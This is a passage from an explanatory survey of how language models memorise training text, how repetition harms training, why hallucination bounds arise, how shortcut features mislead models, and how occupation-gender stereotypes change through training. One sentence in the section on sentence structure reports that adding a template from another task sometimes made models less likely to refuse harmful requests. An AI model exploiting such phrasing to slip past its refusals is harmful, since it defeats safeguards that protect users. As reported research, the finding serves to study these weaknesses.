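Recitation dominated even though these models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, from which duplicate documents had been removed. This probably left many passages that different documents share, such as software licences and web page templates.

Prashanth and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict which passages would be memorised. Additional copies of a passage made memorisation more likely up to five occurrences but made little difference after that. Passages with an unusual opening and a predictable continuation were also more likely to be memorised. An unusual opening often has only one continuation in the whole corpus, so the model isn't trained on any alternatives.

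### Extraction and its limits

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training text. As Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) recount in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that extraction rose with the number of copies of a text in the corpus, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. The relationships were often roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in copies, for example, added a similar amount to the share of text that could be extracted.

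More recent studies have extracted long passages from books. Production models can reproduce much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given the first few tokens of its first chapter, according to work from 2025 and 2026 that Nguyen and colleagues cite. A famous book is an extreme case because so many web pages quote or copy it.

Results for ordinary text are very different. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on carefully deduplicated web text cut into 64-token sequences. With small training sets, they could extract every sequence from a 32-token prompt. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for text the models had never seen. The sequences they could still extract were ones a good model could predict without having seen them.

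However, a model can retain traces of a text even when nobody can extract the text itself. In some of these models, Morris and colleagues could extract none of the training sequences but could still tell them from new ones by their lower loss, with a score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5.

The relationship between frequency and memorisation also depends on how memorisation is defined. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three strings of different frequency. Under a definition that counts a string as memorised once its loss falls below a fixed threshold, the most frequent string was memorised first, after 6 passes through the data, and the other two after 10 and 12.

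They then used a stricter definition, under which memorisation starts when a string's loss falls below the lowest loss the model reaches without training on that string. This reversed the order. Frequent strings share more grammar rules with other strings, so a model can predict them fairly well without having seen them. Part of the usual link between frequency and extraction may therefore come from the model learning the language itself.

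### Bits per parameter

In a 2024 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li used synthetic facts to estimate how much knowledge a model can store in total. They found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, even after they reduced the precision of each parameter to 8 bits. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The information a model has memorised is then the total in the data minus the surprisal that remains after training. As they added sequences, this amount rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. The average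 limit across models was 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.8 with 32-bit parameters.

Two studies from 2026 found lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* trained models on random labels, and Nguyen and colleagues used random binary sequences.

| Source | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
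| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences of unequal frequency | 0.5 to 1 |

All of these studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the proportion depends on the data, the training and the method of counting. Nguyen and colleagues count a sequence only if the model predicts 90% of its bits correctly, so sequences below that threshold add nothing to their total. Their sequences also varied widely in frequency, which Ye and colleagues found lowers the number of facts a model stores. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, but the models in their random-sequence tests had at most 20 million parameters. They describe their figures as lower bounds because training may not find the best solution.

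Even the higher figures are small next to a modern corpus. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B could store about 1.5 trillion bits. It trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, so it had at most a tenth of a bit per token, far too little to store the corpus word for word.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models stored details of individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data than they had capacity to store, the models stored less about each passage and predicted new text better. One theory is that a full model has to save space by storing patterns that many passages share.

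### The speed of memorisation

Larger models also need fewer exposures to memorise a text, and their greater capacity alone does not explain this. To study the effect without the influence of language, Nguyen and colleagues generated 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits and sampled them with frequencies following Zipf's law.

Models memorised rare sequences after fewer exposures than common ones. In 12-layer models, a sequence ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many exposures, so the models memorised it only about twice as late in training. The models reached rare sequences later, when they had become faster at memorising. In larger models, this pattern extended to rarer sequences.

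To check that practice was the cause, the researchers replaced every sequence with a new one partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. After the switch, the largest one-layer model (57 million parameters) memorised some sequences after a single exposure.

The attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, seem to learn a reusable way of identifying a sequence. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, store most of the sequence's content. After the switch to new sequences, the one-layer models had forgotten the old ones, but putting the old feed-forward weights back restored part of the memory.

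The number of exposures needed to memorise a given text can therefore fall during training. This may be one reason recollection grows so quickly with model size, though natural language has patterns that these random sequences lack.

### When repetition harms a model

Memorising repeated text can worsen a model's predictions on other text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on a mix of 90% fresh text and 10% repeated documents. They varied the number of repeats but kept the repeated share at 10%, so more repeats meant fewer distinct documents in that share.

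Repetition did the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats. The worst case was about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token pool for the smallest model, and about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token pool for the largest. This is probably because a model soon memorises a tiny pool, which then produces hardly any gradient, and a large pool repeated a few times is almost as good as fresh text, whereas at intermediate numbers of repeats the model keeps adjusting to details of the pool. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data, so the effect does not require a transformer.

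Across the experiments, the worst setting raised the loss on new text by 1% to 4%. But loss falls slowly with additional computation, so even a small increase can cancel the benefit of a lot of computation. The largest model did no better than a model trained without repetition on 67% of the computation. If the repeated tokens had been useless but harmless, that figure should have been closer to 90%, so repetition also interfered with learning from the fresh text. The 67% figure depends on a curve fitted to only six models.

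Limited capacity does not seem to explain the peak. Even at 10 bits per token, the largest model's worst pool would contain only about 0.13 bits per parameter, less than any capacity estimate. The worst pool also grew about 90-fold when the number of parameters grew tenfold, whereas capacity grows only in proportion to parameters. Faster memorisation in larger models might explain the difference.

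Repeating a whole corpus a few times does much less damage. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. In models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

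They also fitted a formula for the extra loss compared with fresh text, in bits per byte:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

This gives about 0.003 for a model with 300 million parameters trained for four passes over 6 billion unique tokens, and 0.05 for four passes over 400 million. It also explains why studies disagree about whether larger models tolerate repetition worse. The best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion when the set of unique text was fixed, but it hardly changed when the amount of unique text grew with the model.

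The timing of repetitions also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one part of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though each text appeared equally often.

### Near-duplicates in larger models

Deduplication usually looks for matching words, but two texts can also repeat each other in meaning. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to such texts as duplicates. They translated 1,000 English web documents into Chinese, French and German, and compared the gradients of each document and its translation. In weaker models, a document's gradient was often no more similar to its translation's than to an unrelated English document's. In more capable models, the gradients of a document and its translation were more alike, so training on each version would change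 the model in more similar ways.

Their theory gives the number of effectively independent documents as

n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1) / K)

where n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings, assumed equally common, and ρ is the share of the variation in gradients that comes from meaning. If 1,000 documents express 100 meanings, they are worth about 500 independent documents when ρ is 0.1 but only about 100 when it is 0.9. The same corpus can therefore be less varied for a more capable model.

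Larger corpora also contain more near-duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues measured how similar each document was to its closest neighbour in samples of up to 100 million documents. In the largest samples, this similarity rose faster than expected from the trend in smaller ones. In synthetic text, this faster rise began in corpora about a tenth as large.

They trained on exact repeats, which they describe as a worst case, because their models, with up to 344 million parameters, were too small to recognise near-duplicates. They therefore did not show directly that near-duplicates harm training. Limiting the number of unique documents did little harm to the smaller models and much more to the larger ones. Even when gradients are similar, varied wording can still help a model use a fact.

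### The seen-once bound

Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model must make errors on isolated facts at a rate that depends on how many of them appear only once in the training data. They assumed that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that every answer in the training data is correct.

The proof builds on an estimate associated with Alan Turing. Suppose we remove one example at random from a corpus of birthdays. The rest of the corpus lacks that person's birthday exactly when the removed example was the only one about them. The share of examples whose person appears only once therefore estimates the chance that a new example will be about someone not in the corpus.

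A model cannot know the birthdays of people it has never read about. If the corpus usually states a date and seldom says that the date is unknown, a model that fits the corpus will also state a date, and it will almost always be wrong. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of examples whose question appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers to which it assigns high probability and the total probability of those same answers in the data.

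If s is 20% and δ is zero, a corpus of 100 million birthday statements gives a minimum error rate of about 18%. With one million statements, the minimum is about 8%, because the correction for sample size is larger. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above s.

The share s is a fraction of the examples, not of the people. If a corpus has 1,000 examples, with 200 people mentioned once and ten people mentioned 80 times each, s is 20%, although 95% of the people appear only once. A model could memorise all 200 of those birthdays without violating the bound, because the unavoidable errors would concern people who are missing from the corpus.

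### How well the premises hold

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model cannot avoid errors just by giving up calibration if it still produces statements that were not in its training data. Suppose only one in a million plausible new statements is true and the model has no way to tell which. Almost all the probability it gives to new statements will then go to false ones. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it does not cover conclusions that a model can work out, such as the answer to a sum.

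Real models may not be perfectly calibrated. The GPT-4 results that Kalai and colleagues reprint as evidence of calibration cover only multiple-choice questions, which differ greatly from open-ended statements about people. Post-training can also teach a model to say it does not know, so the bound does not make false statements inevitable in a finished system.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with bigram models trained on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which allowed their error rate to stay below the share of facts that appeared only once.

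Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving some examples extra weight. In some cases, adding weight to about 6% of the examples halved the number of false records, because the models generated the favoured facts more often. In T5-Small, an older language model fine-tuned on biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced false statements by about 40%. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns therefore question whether all duplicates should be removed from training data, but they warn that a model may repeat the favoured facts too often.

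*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeated the film experiment and found only a modest, uneven benefit from the additional weight. Other kinds of miscalibration do not help. Adding random noise, as some methods do to protect the privacy of training data, increased the number of false records. Miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate that the theorem guarantees, but the actual rate can still rise.

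The bound also leaves out many of the errors that real models make. Kalai and Vempala (2023), who introduced an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for errors on facts seen more than once. But Gu and colleagues' small model recalled almost nothing after 3,000 exposures to each biography, because it had too little capacity. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models fabricated more about concepts that were rarer in their training data, and finds that models respond to invented concepts much as they do to rare ones. Errors therefore seem to decline gradually as frequency rises, with no sharp change between one exposure and two.

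### Whether memorisation is necessary

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that accurate learning can require memorisation. Feldman studied classifiers, which assign labels to examples. A classifier memorises an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but would be unlikely to if the example were left out. Memorisation can be necessary because, when data have a long tail of rare cases, a single training example may be the only information about a kind of case that will come up again.

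The reasoning behind the seen-once bound also gives an estimate of how often a model needs a fact it has seen only once. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 birthday statements has 200 people who appear once and 60 who appear twice. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that no other statement about that person remains is 200 in 1,000, so about 20% of new statements should concern people the corpus never mentions. The chance that exactly one other statement remains is 120 in 1,000, so about 12% of new statements should concern people the corpus mentions once. A model can answer questions about these people only if it memorises birthdays after seeing them once. There is no way to predict which of the 200 people will come up again, so the model has to memorise some birthdays it will never use.

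The same argument implies that a model will memorise errors. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, points out that a learner cannot distinguish useful rare examples from mislabelled ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can reduce accuracy if many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

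Feldman's argument is more convincing for isolated facts than for exact text. A question and its answer resemble an example and its label, and a model can know the answer only by storing it. A model does not usually need the exact wording of a passage to use the information in it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised details also help models handle new combinations of rare features.

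Ghosh and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in text generation. Their models learned different strings at different speeds, so by the time a model predicted new strings best, it had usually memorised some of its training strings. They conclude that language models cannot feasibly learn without memorising, but still regard memorisation as overfitting to individual strings. When they trained less often on strings a model had already learned, it memorised less, and its predictions on new strings became more even and often better on average. At least some of the memorisation in ordinary training was therefore unnecessary.

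## Spurious associations

A spurious association is a pattern that can hold across thousands of training examples and lower the training loss, but leads to wrong predictions when the cause or rule that determines the target gives a different result. Researchers call the cue behind such an association a shortcut.

### A judgement relative to use

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, whether it arises by chance or because a third factor influences both variables. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word this way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 4%. Researchers more often called a correlation spurious because it did not generalise to new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was one that a person would not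 use (18%). Some papers included more than one of these reasons.

A correlation can be useful without being causal. In Bell and Wang's example, the tide predicts how bright the night will be because the phase of the moon affects both. Other correlations are useful only in some places. In one study they discuss, a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use a metal marker that technicians place on the patient, because both the marker's position and the rate of pneumonia varied between hospitals. The marker improved predictions at those hospitals but could cause errors at others. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so researchers have to decide which new data matter before they can call one spurious.

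*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) works out the cost of a shortcut for squared error. Let h be a model's prediction, y the target, and h̄ the same prediction averaged over the values of the spurious feature, with the other features held fixed. Then

average of (h − y)² = average of (h̄ − y)² + average of (h − h̄)²

The last term is the variation that the spurious feature causes in the prediction, so a model that ignored the feature would have a lower error. The equation holds only if the feature carries no information about the target beyond what the other features provide where people use the model. The feature may carry such information in the training data, and then relying on it can reduce the error there.

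### Shortcuts that add information

Suppose a model must predict whether a restaurant review ends in "recommended" or "avoid", which are equally common. The reviewer's opinion of the food predicts the ending correctly 80% of the time. In the training data, whether the review mentions music predicts it correctly 90% of the time, and the two cues' errors are independent.

A model that uses only the food has an average loss of at least 0.72 bits on the ending. Using the music as well lowers this minimum to 0.36 bits, so likelihood training favours using it. When the cues disagree, the best model gives a probability of 69% to the ending the music predicts. On reviews where the music matches the ending only 10% of the time, that model picks the right ending 10% of the time, whereas a model that uses only the food would still be right 80% of the time.

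More training, more capacity or more data of the same kind would not remove this shortcut, because the distribution that minimises the loss depends on it.

### Shortcuts that add nothing

If the opinion of the food always matched the ending, mentions of music would add no information, and the best model could ignore them. Trained models often use such shortcuts anyway. In a standard image test, models must tell land birds from water birds, and the bird alone determines the answer. Yet Puli, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary training gave only 71% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, 2023).

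One cause of spurious associations is stopping training too early. Suppose a model predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1, from two features. The perfect cue always equals y, and the shortcut equals y in 90% of examples and −y in the rest. The model's score is a times the perfect cue plus b times the shortcut, and an example's margin is its score times its label. The margin is therefore a + b when the shortcut equals y and a − b when it doesn't. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is close to e^(−margin) for large margins.

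With the simpler loss and both weights starting at zero, b at first grows at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the rate of a. It stops growing when the two groups pull on it equally, which happens when

0.9 × e^(−b) = 0.1 × e^b, so b = ½ × ln 9 ≈ 1.10

The perfect cue's weight keeps growing, so the shortcut's relative weight falls towards zero, but growth slows as the loss shrinks. The table gives the solution for very small steps, with training time measured as the step size times the number of steps:

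| Training time | Shortcut's weight relative to the perfect cue's |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.5 |
| 98,000 | 0.1 |
| 5.8 billion | 0.05 |

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that, in a broader class of such tasks, the shortcut's relative influence declines only in proportion to 1/ln(training time). The decline is slower when the shortcut is more reliable.

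Repeating some training examples can make a neural network rely more on a spurious feature, even when the best prediction for every image stays the same. In one experiment, researchers made two copies of each image in a dataset and added a feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. In a second version of the dataset, they repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the second version relied more on the added feature, although the repeats contained no new images and the original picture still determined the label.

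### The margin argument

In the two-feature example, unlimited training would eventually make the shortcut's relative weight negligible. Puli and colleagues showed that in a slightly more realistic setting, the shortcut would keep a non-negligible relative weight however long training continued.

Their argument starts from the fact that once a model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights by the same factor lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their proportions settle. As they grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to account for most of the loss, since an example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times the loss of one with a margin of 10. Gradient descent on a linear model therefore tends towards the proportions that make the smallest margin as large as possible for a given sum of squared weights. The weights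 with the smallest sum of squares that give every example a margin of at least 1 have these same proportions.

With only two features, those weights are a = 1 and b = 0, because any reliance on the shortcut reduces the exceptions' margins. Puli and colleagues gave the shortcut values of +10 and −10 instead of +1 and −1, so a small weight on it has a large effect. They also added noise features, random numbers unrelated to the label, which a model can use to memorise the exceptions.

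In a training set of 1,000 examples with 10 exceptions to the shortcut and 10,000 noise features, a model that uses only the perfect cue needs a weight of 1, so its squared weights sum to 1. Alternatively, a weight of 0.13 on the shortcut gives the 990 ordinary examples a margin of 1.3 and the exceptions a margin of −1.3. Small weights on the noise features, fitted to the exceptions, can then raise each exception's margin by about 2.5 while typically changing the other margins by less than 0.1. Every margin is now about 1 or more, but the squared weights sum to only 0.023. If both solutions were scaled to the same sum of squared weights, the smallest margin would be more than six times as large with the shortcut as with the perfect cue.

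This solution fails on new exceptions, because their noise is different and only the shortcut's −1.3 remains. Puli and colleagues proved that the largest-margin solution almost always depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue when there are few enough exceptions, enough noise features and a strong enough shortcut. They trained a linear model with 300 features on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut was right 90% of the time. The model classified all of these examples correctly, but even after 50,000 passes through the data, it scored below 40% on new examples in which the shortcut was right 10% of the time.

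### From classification to next-token prediction

A classifier's training examples usually have one right answer each, but the same context in a corpus can have several continuations, so the loss can be lowest at a finite difference between their logits. In the toy corpus, the loss after "The capital of France is" is lowest when the logit of Paris exceeds that of Lyon by ln 99, or about 4.6. But lowering the logit of Port Vila always reduces the loss.

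Thrampoulidis studied gradient descent in a linear model that has fixed context vectors and can fit the data. He proved that the logit gaps between tokens that follow a context settle at finite values that match the tokens' proportions, while the margin over tokens that never follow it grows without limit. The weights grow in a direction that depends on which tokens follow each context, not on how often they do.

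Uncertainty in the label should therefore make a model rely less on shortcuts. If the label in the two-feature example matched the reliable cue only 95% of the time, whatever the value of the shortcut, the best score would be finite and put no weight on the shortcut. Training would approach that score without the extreme slowdown shown in the table.

However, most long contexts have only one recorded continuation, like a labelled example. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* points out that some tokens never follow a context in the training data because they would be invalid there, and others only because the sample is finite. A model with enough capacity could increase the recorded token's margin over both kinds. The margin argument therefore probably applies best to fine-tuning, where a model may pass several times through a small dataset with one accepted answer per question.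 It applies less well to pretraining with a single pass through the corpus, because one pass leaves the loss far from its minimum.

### Sentence structure and subject area

Language models can also use a sentence's form as a shortcut to its subject matter. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. These covered 17 relations, such as a place's country or a work's genre. Each relation had its own syntactic template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was neutral, as in "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that it would not reveal the relation.

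They then tested the models with each relation's own template and with templates from other subject areas. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, or paraphrased the sentence with a new structure. The 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model gave the expected answer at these rates:

| Wording | Relation's own template | Another area's template |
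|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The smaller models also lost 41 to 51 percentage points when the template changed but the wording otherwise matched training. Antonyms made almost no difference with the original template, so the models' answers depended little on that part of the meaning. But the answers did not depend on structure alone, since random words in the same structure led to mostly wrong answers.

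The training data make these results less surprising. Because the wording was neutral, the form of the sentence was the main clue to which relation a prompt was about, so using that form lowered the loss. The neutral wording also made the test prompts ambiguous. For example, stating only that France has an established relationship with something does not specify whether the answer should be a continent or a capital.

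Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on ordinary tasks. They called a template "in-domain" if the model had answered correctly with its original wording and "cross-domain" if it had not. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo 2 7B classified the sentiment of tweets correctly 85% of the time with in-domain templates and 48% with cross-domain ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both. Some of the drop follows from how the templates were grouped. OLMo 2 was the only one of these models known to have trained on the templates. In a separate test, adding a template from another kind of task sometimes made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

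### Confident errors caused by correlation

Developers often try to catch false answers by looking for signs of uncertainty. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested whether this works when a correlation makes the false answer likely. They invented 20,000 people with biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, but linked surnames to particular attributes, such as birth cities. Each person had the attribute linked to their surname with probability ρ, and a random one otherwise. They pretrained models on varied biographies of 10,000 people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, and kept the other 10,000 for testing.

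Suppose there are 200 possible birth cities. If ρ is 0, the best model spreads its prediction for an unfamiliar person evenly over all 200, with an entropy of 7.6 bits. If ρ is 0.9, the best model gives a probability of 90% to the city linked to the person's surname, and the entropy falls to 1.2 bits. One in ten of these answers will be wrong, but the model gives the wrong answers the same 90% probability as the right ones.

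The detectors that Wang and colleagues tested used the probability of the answer, the entropy of the predictions, attention patterns, or a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9. The same happened when they continued pretraining an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

They also fine-tuned models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the models refused less often and also recalled fewer facts about familiar people. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. These experiments concern whether anyone can detect errors, while Kalai and colleagues' bound concerns how often models make them.

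Wang and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how often the people, places and things in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. When this overlap was greater, models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often. In two open models, most detectors did little better than chance on the questions with the most overlap. The measure also counts genuine relationships, and questions with high overlap may differ in other ways, so the results are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it.

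### The theorem on kernel models

Wang and colleagues also proved that the problem arises in kernel regression, a method that predicts a new example's label from the labels of similar training examples. In their simplified data, labels are +1 or −1. In "correlation" regions, one label has a probability of 99%, so the average label is 0.98 or −0.98. In a "noisy" region, both labels are equally likely, and a model can reliably predict an example's label only by memorising it. The detector flags a prediction as unreliable if its absolute value is below a threshold.

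The theorem covers models that fit every training label exactly and still predict well on new data. As the training set grows, their predictions for unseen examples approach ±0.98 in the correlation regions and zero in the noisy region. A threshold below 0.98 can therefore catch guesses in the noisy region but will miss errors in the correlation regions.

A model can avoid this if its kernel is so narrow that each training example affects predictions only for very similar inputs. Its predictions for all unseen examples are then near zero, which makes guesses easy to detect, but the model learns nothing that applies to new cases. Kernel regression approximates some very wide neural networks, but the theorem doesn't cover language models as developers train them in practice. The theorem also applies only to detectors that use the model's confidence, so it doesn't rule out checking answers against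 an outside source.

### Generalising from correlations

Relying on correlation causes confident errors, but it also lets models make correct predictions about unfamiliar cases. In the example with 200 cities, a model that uses surnames predicts an unfamiliar person's birth city correctly 90% of the time, while a model that ignores them is correct 0.5% of the time. Even in the theorem's correlation regions, 99% of the confident predictions are right.

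Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that one mechanism produces both generalization and hallucination. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about fictitious people, such as the city where each person lives. For a fifth of the people, the data also included a second fact that depended on the first. In one version the pairing was realistic, so people in Paris spoke French. Other versions used false or arbitrary pairings, such as linking the country where people lived to a programming language. They then checked how highly the models ranked the matching second fact for everyone else, with 0 as the top rank.

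With realistic pairings, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13. With arbitrary pairings, it ranged from 0.15 to 4.55, depending on the model and the pairing. Choosing at random among the five possible second facts would give an average of 2, so some models learned the arbitrary pairings well and others hardly learned them. Pretraining probably helped with the realistic pairings because the models already associated Paris with French.

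Huang, Zhu and colleagues also analysed a one-layer transformer. As in Ma and colleagues' analysis of reversed facts, the simplest table of weights fills in missing links, here for people whose second fact is missing. If every training fact has a margin of at least 1, the guaranteed margin for these people is

√(people with both facts / people with only the first)

up to a maximum of 1. With the proportions in the experiment it is √(1/4), or 0.5. The formula makes no distinction between causal and arbitrary links, so a preference for simple solutions can't by itself separate useful generalisations from false ones.

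### Data that break a shortcut

Training data can distinguish a shortcut from the intended cue only if it includes cases where the two disagree. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) created a shortcut by removing these cases, including complaints about ambiance, from a set of restaurant reviews. This left only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that did not. In the remaining 4,038 examples, a model could predict the sentiment equally well by looking only for mentions of ambiance.

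In the two-feature example, the shortcut's weight settles at half the logarithm of the ratio of ordinary examples to exceptions. With 900 ordinary examples and 100 exceptions, the weight is 1.10. Adding 300 exceptions lowers it to 0.41, and adding 800 instead lowers it to zero.

Exceptions added to the training data should differ from those already in it. Puli and colleagues note that giving existing exceptions more weight does not change the largest-margin solution, because the model can still memorise them. Removing ordinary examples can change it, but the model then has less data and is more likely to overfit. Shaib and colleagues similarly recommend varying sentence structure within each subject area, so that structure no longer identifies the subject. In the terms used earlier, the data need more breadth in the feature that the shortcut depends on.

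If a shortcut carries real information, balancing the data to remove it makes some predictions worse. A model trained on text in which surnames were unrelated to birthplaces would not make confident guesses based on surnames, but it would predict birthplaces less accurately wherever the correlation holds.

Developers also have to know about a shortcut before they can write exceptions to it. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method in which a language model searches unlabelled training examples for surface patterns that the task does not logically require. The model writes each pattern as a short true-or-false program that researchers can run on any text. A second model then edits texts to test whether the pattern affects a classifier's answers.

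As a remedy, Puli and colleagues changed the loss to penalise very large margins, which removes much of the advantage of combining a strong shortcut with memorised exceptions. On a dataset of online comments, where mentions of demographic groups were a shortcut for toxicity, this raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 61% to between 66% and 68%, without labels for the shortcut. The models were classifiers, and each comment had one right answer. In a language model, the penalty could also pull the next-token probabilities away from the proportions in the data.

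## Harmful associations: stereotypes and text about AI

Shortcuts fail when conditions change, but a harmful association can keep predicting text accurately as long as people write the same way. If most writers refer to engineers as "he", a model that predicts "he" after "engineer" has a lower loss than one that doesn't.

### Harm and the loss

The loss does not depend on whether a text is harmful or whether it is true. An insult and a line from a recipe add the same amount to the loss if they are equally long and equally predictable. Developers who want to discourage a harmful association therefore have to change the data or use another objective in post-training.

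However, a model can lower its loss by learning where a claim occurs. Suppose 1,000 passages contain the words "People from Tarnock are", 200 of them on a hostile forum and 800 elsewhere. The next word is "thieves" in 90% of the forum passages and 1% of the others. If the earlier text reveals the source, the best model gives "thieves" a probability of 90% on the forum and 1% elsewhere. A model that ignores the source gives it 18.8% everywhere. If we count only whether the next word is "thieves", this model's average loss is 0.70 bits, compared with 0.16 for the best model. A model can therefore learn that the claim is common on the forum without repeating it in an encyclopaedia article.

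Prompts that give no hint of a source are riskier. If the prompt fits both kinds of passage equally well, the best model's probability for "thieves" is again 18.8%. A chatbot's instructions and the user's question also form a context, so its answers depend partly on which training texts that context resembles.

### Gender and occupation in the OLMo models

Stereotypes about gender and occupation are relatively easy to trace, because researchers can count words such as "he" and "she" near job titles. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this for 220 occupations in Dolma, the public corpus used to train OLMo 7B. They sampled 100,000 documents per occupation and counted the gendered words in sentences that named it. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones.

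They then generated over three million responses from the base model and two post-trained versions, using prompts such as "On a typical day, the carpenter". They kept only the responses whose gendered words all belonged to one gender. Their score is the total variation distance from an even split, which for two genders is how far the male share is from 50%. A score of 0.37 therefore means a split of 87% to 13%.

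| Occupations | Dolma sample | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

In construction, the male share rose from about 87% in the corpus to about 93% in the base model's responses. Instruction tuning brought computing close to an even split, using more balanced data in which 39% of the gendered words near occupations were female. The version with preference training mentioned women more often than men in most occupations, which probably explains why healthcare support moved so far from balance. The average score after post-training therefore does not show the new skew toward women. Responses about traditionally male jobs still mentioned women less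 often than responses about other jobs. The prompts may account for some of the change, because the post-trained models received questions and the base model received unfinished sentences.

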